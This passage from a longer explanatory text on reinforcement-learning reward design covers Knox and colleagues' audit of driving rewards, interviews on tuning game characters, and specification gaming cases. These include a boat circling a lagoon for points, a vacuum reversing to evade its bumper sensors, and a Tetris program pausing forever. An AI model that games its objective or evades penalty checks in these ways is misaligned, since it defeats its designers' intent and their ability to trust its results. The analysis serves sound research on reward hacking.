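Knox and colleagues compared the returns of a car that crashes halfway and one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. In a reward by Jianyu Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) for a simulated roundabout, a crash loses 10 points, but a car at its best speed earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of about 600 for crashing halfway, −50 for staying parked and 1,225 for arriving. A skilled agent still has a strong reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the episode and loses it about 620 points compared with arriving. But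 an agent that can't drive safely gets a higher return by driving and crashing halfway than by staying parked.

The two remaining rewards put crashing below parking, so Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes each one tolerates. In a reward by Isele and colleagues (2018) for crossing junctions, the car gains 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a crash and loses 0.01 at every step. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps and is worth 0.8. A crash halfway is worth −10.1, and waiting until time runs out after 100 steps is worth −1. If the car makes $N$ successful crossings for every crash, driving and waiting have the same return when

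$$0.8N - 10.1 = -1 \times (N+1),$$

so when $N$ is about 5. Driving is better than waiting for any car that succeeds more than about five times per crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this allows a crash roughly every 110 metres.

The other reward allowed about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To require even that driver's level of safety, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

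These figures show when not driving at all would earn more reward than driving. They don't predict how often a trained car will crash, because the best policy avoids every crash it can avoid without losing much reward. A designer can make the same calculation for a milder habit, such as a robot's twitching. If arriving earns 10 points and each twitch loses 0.1, a robot that crosses the room scores higher than one that stands still, provided it twitches fewer than 100 times. A designer who finds 100 twitches unacceptable needs a higher penalty weight or a limit on twitches.

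Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a very high crash penalty could leave an untrained car stuck doing nothing, so they suggest raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

### The labour of tuning game characters

Designers have to balance careful checks against other demands on their time. In *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create computer-controlled characters for games. Seven worked at large studios and four at small ones, mostly with conventional hand-written techniques. The other six worked in industrial research labs and used machine learning.

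Training was slow because the researchers couldn't speed up the commercial games they worked with. One engineer's first agent collected five samples of experience per second and needed a few million, so one experiment would have taken a couple of weeks. A designer said each round of setting a goal, training, watching the result and adjusting took days, and the team could run only one round at a time, which limited how many ideas they could try. At three days per round, the 343 combinations of weights in Roy and colleagues' search would take almost three years.

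Someone also has to judge each result. Graphs of the return were a poor guide, and a suspiciously high return could mean the agent had found an exploit, so the lab staff watched the agents play. One engineer called this tedious. A designer at a large studio said the most important criterion was whether a character was fun to play against, which is hard to write as a reward or a side cost.

Developers who wrote behaviour by hand also found tuning tedious. One warned that changing a parameter without a matching change elsewhere could easily cause dangerous behaviour accidentally, and others couldn't always tell whether a change had made any difference. The difficulty of tuning penalty weights is thus one case of a wider problem, which is that behaviour that depends on many interacting numbers is hard to tune. The interviews cover a small group, recruited partly through personal contacts. Faster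 training may also have shortened the delays since then.

### Failures from rewards and from penalties

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent's reward was this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

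*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward. According to OpenAI, however, the points were the game's own score, and nobody had added them to speed up learning. This affects the remedy because a designer can remove a badly chosen shaping reward and keep the reward for finishing, but this agent would have had no reward left without the points for targets.

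Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases in which a system met its objective as written but not as intended. In many of them, as in the boat race, the system collects a reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A copy of the collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, also includes the bicycle and a simulated pancake-making robot that threw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the pancake's time off the ground.

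Other cases involve avoiding a penalty or a loss. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and discouraged it from hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back, and so evaded its sensors much as the surging robot evaded the reversal counter. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and the forces registered as zero, which gave it a perfect score. A program playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, resembling an agent in the inaction trap.

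The collection contains fewer cases of this sort, but that doesn't show that penalties are safer. Nobody recorded how many agents people trained without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Contributors send in behaviour that surprises them, such as a boat on fire, but a robot that stands still may look to them like an ordinary failed training run. Knox and colleagues add that trial and error probably removes the worst loopholes before publication. Many entries also involve evolutionary algorithms or simulator bugs rather than reinforcement learning with a badly chosen reward. The collection is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and a useful source of test cases for a new penalty.

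### Whether practice has changed

Three years after Knox and colleagues' audit, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from their manual checks. It considered some of these checks impractical because driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand that a reward never encourages unwanted behaviour. It suggested programs that generate critical traffic situations as a first step towards automatic validation.

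*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) still uses the boat race to introduce the problem. Its remedy lets the agent pursue the written reward only while it stays close to a reference behaviour, which reduces the harm from a faulty reward without requiring the designer to find the fault.

Some of the methods described earlier, such as adjusted multipliers, set the penalty weight automatically. The papers on them show what researchers have tried, but they don't establish how most designers now work.

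A designer can also ask a language model to write the reward. This may save labour, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that such a reward can still change the best policy. Knox and colleagues' checks still apply, because they depend on what the reward contains rather than who wrote it. A language model that only rated how good each state is could make the same mistake as the participant whose agent was best off drinking for ever.
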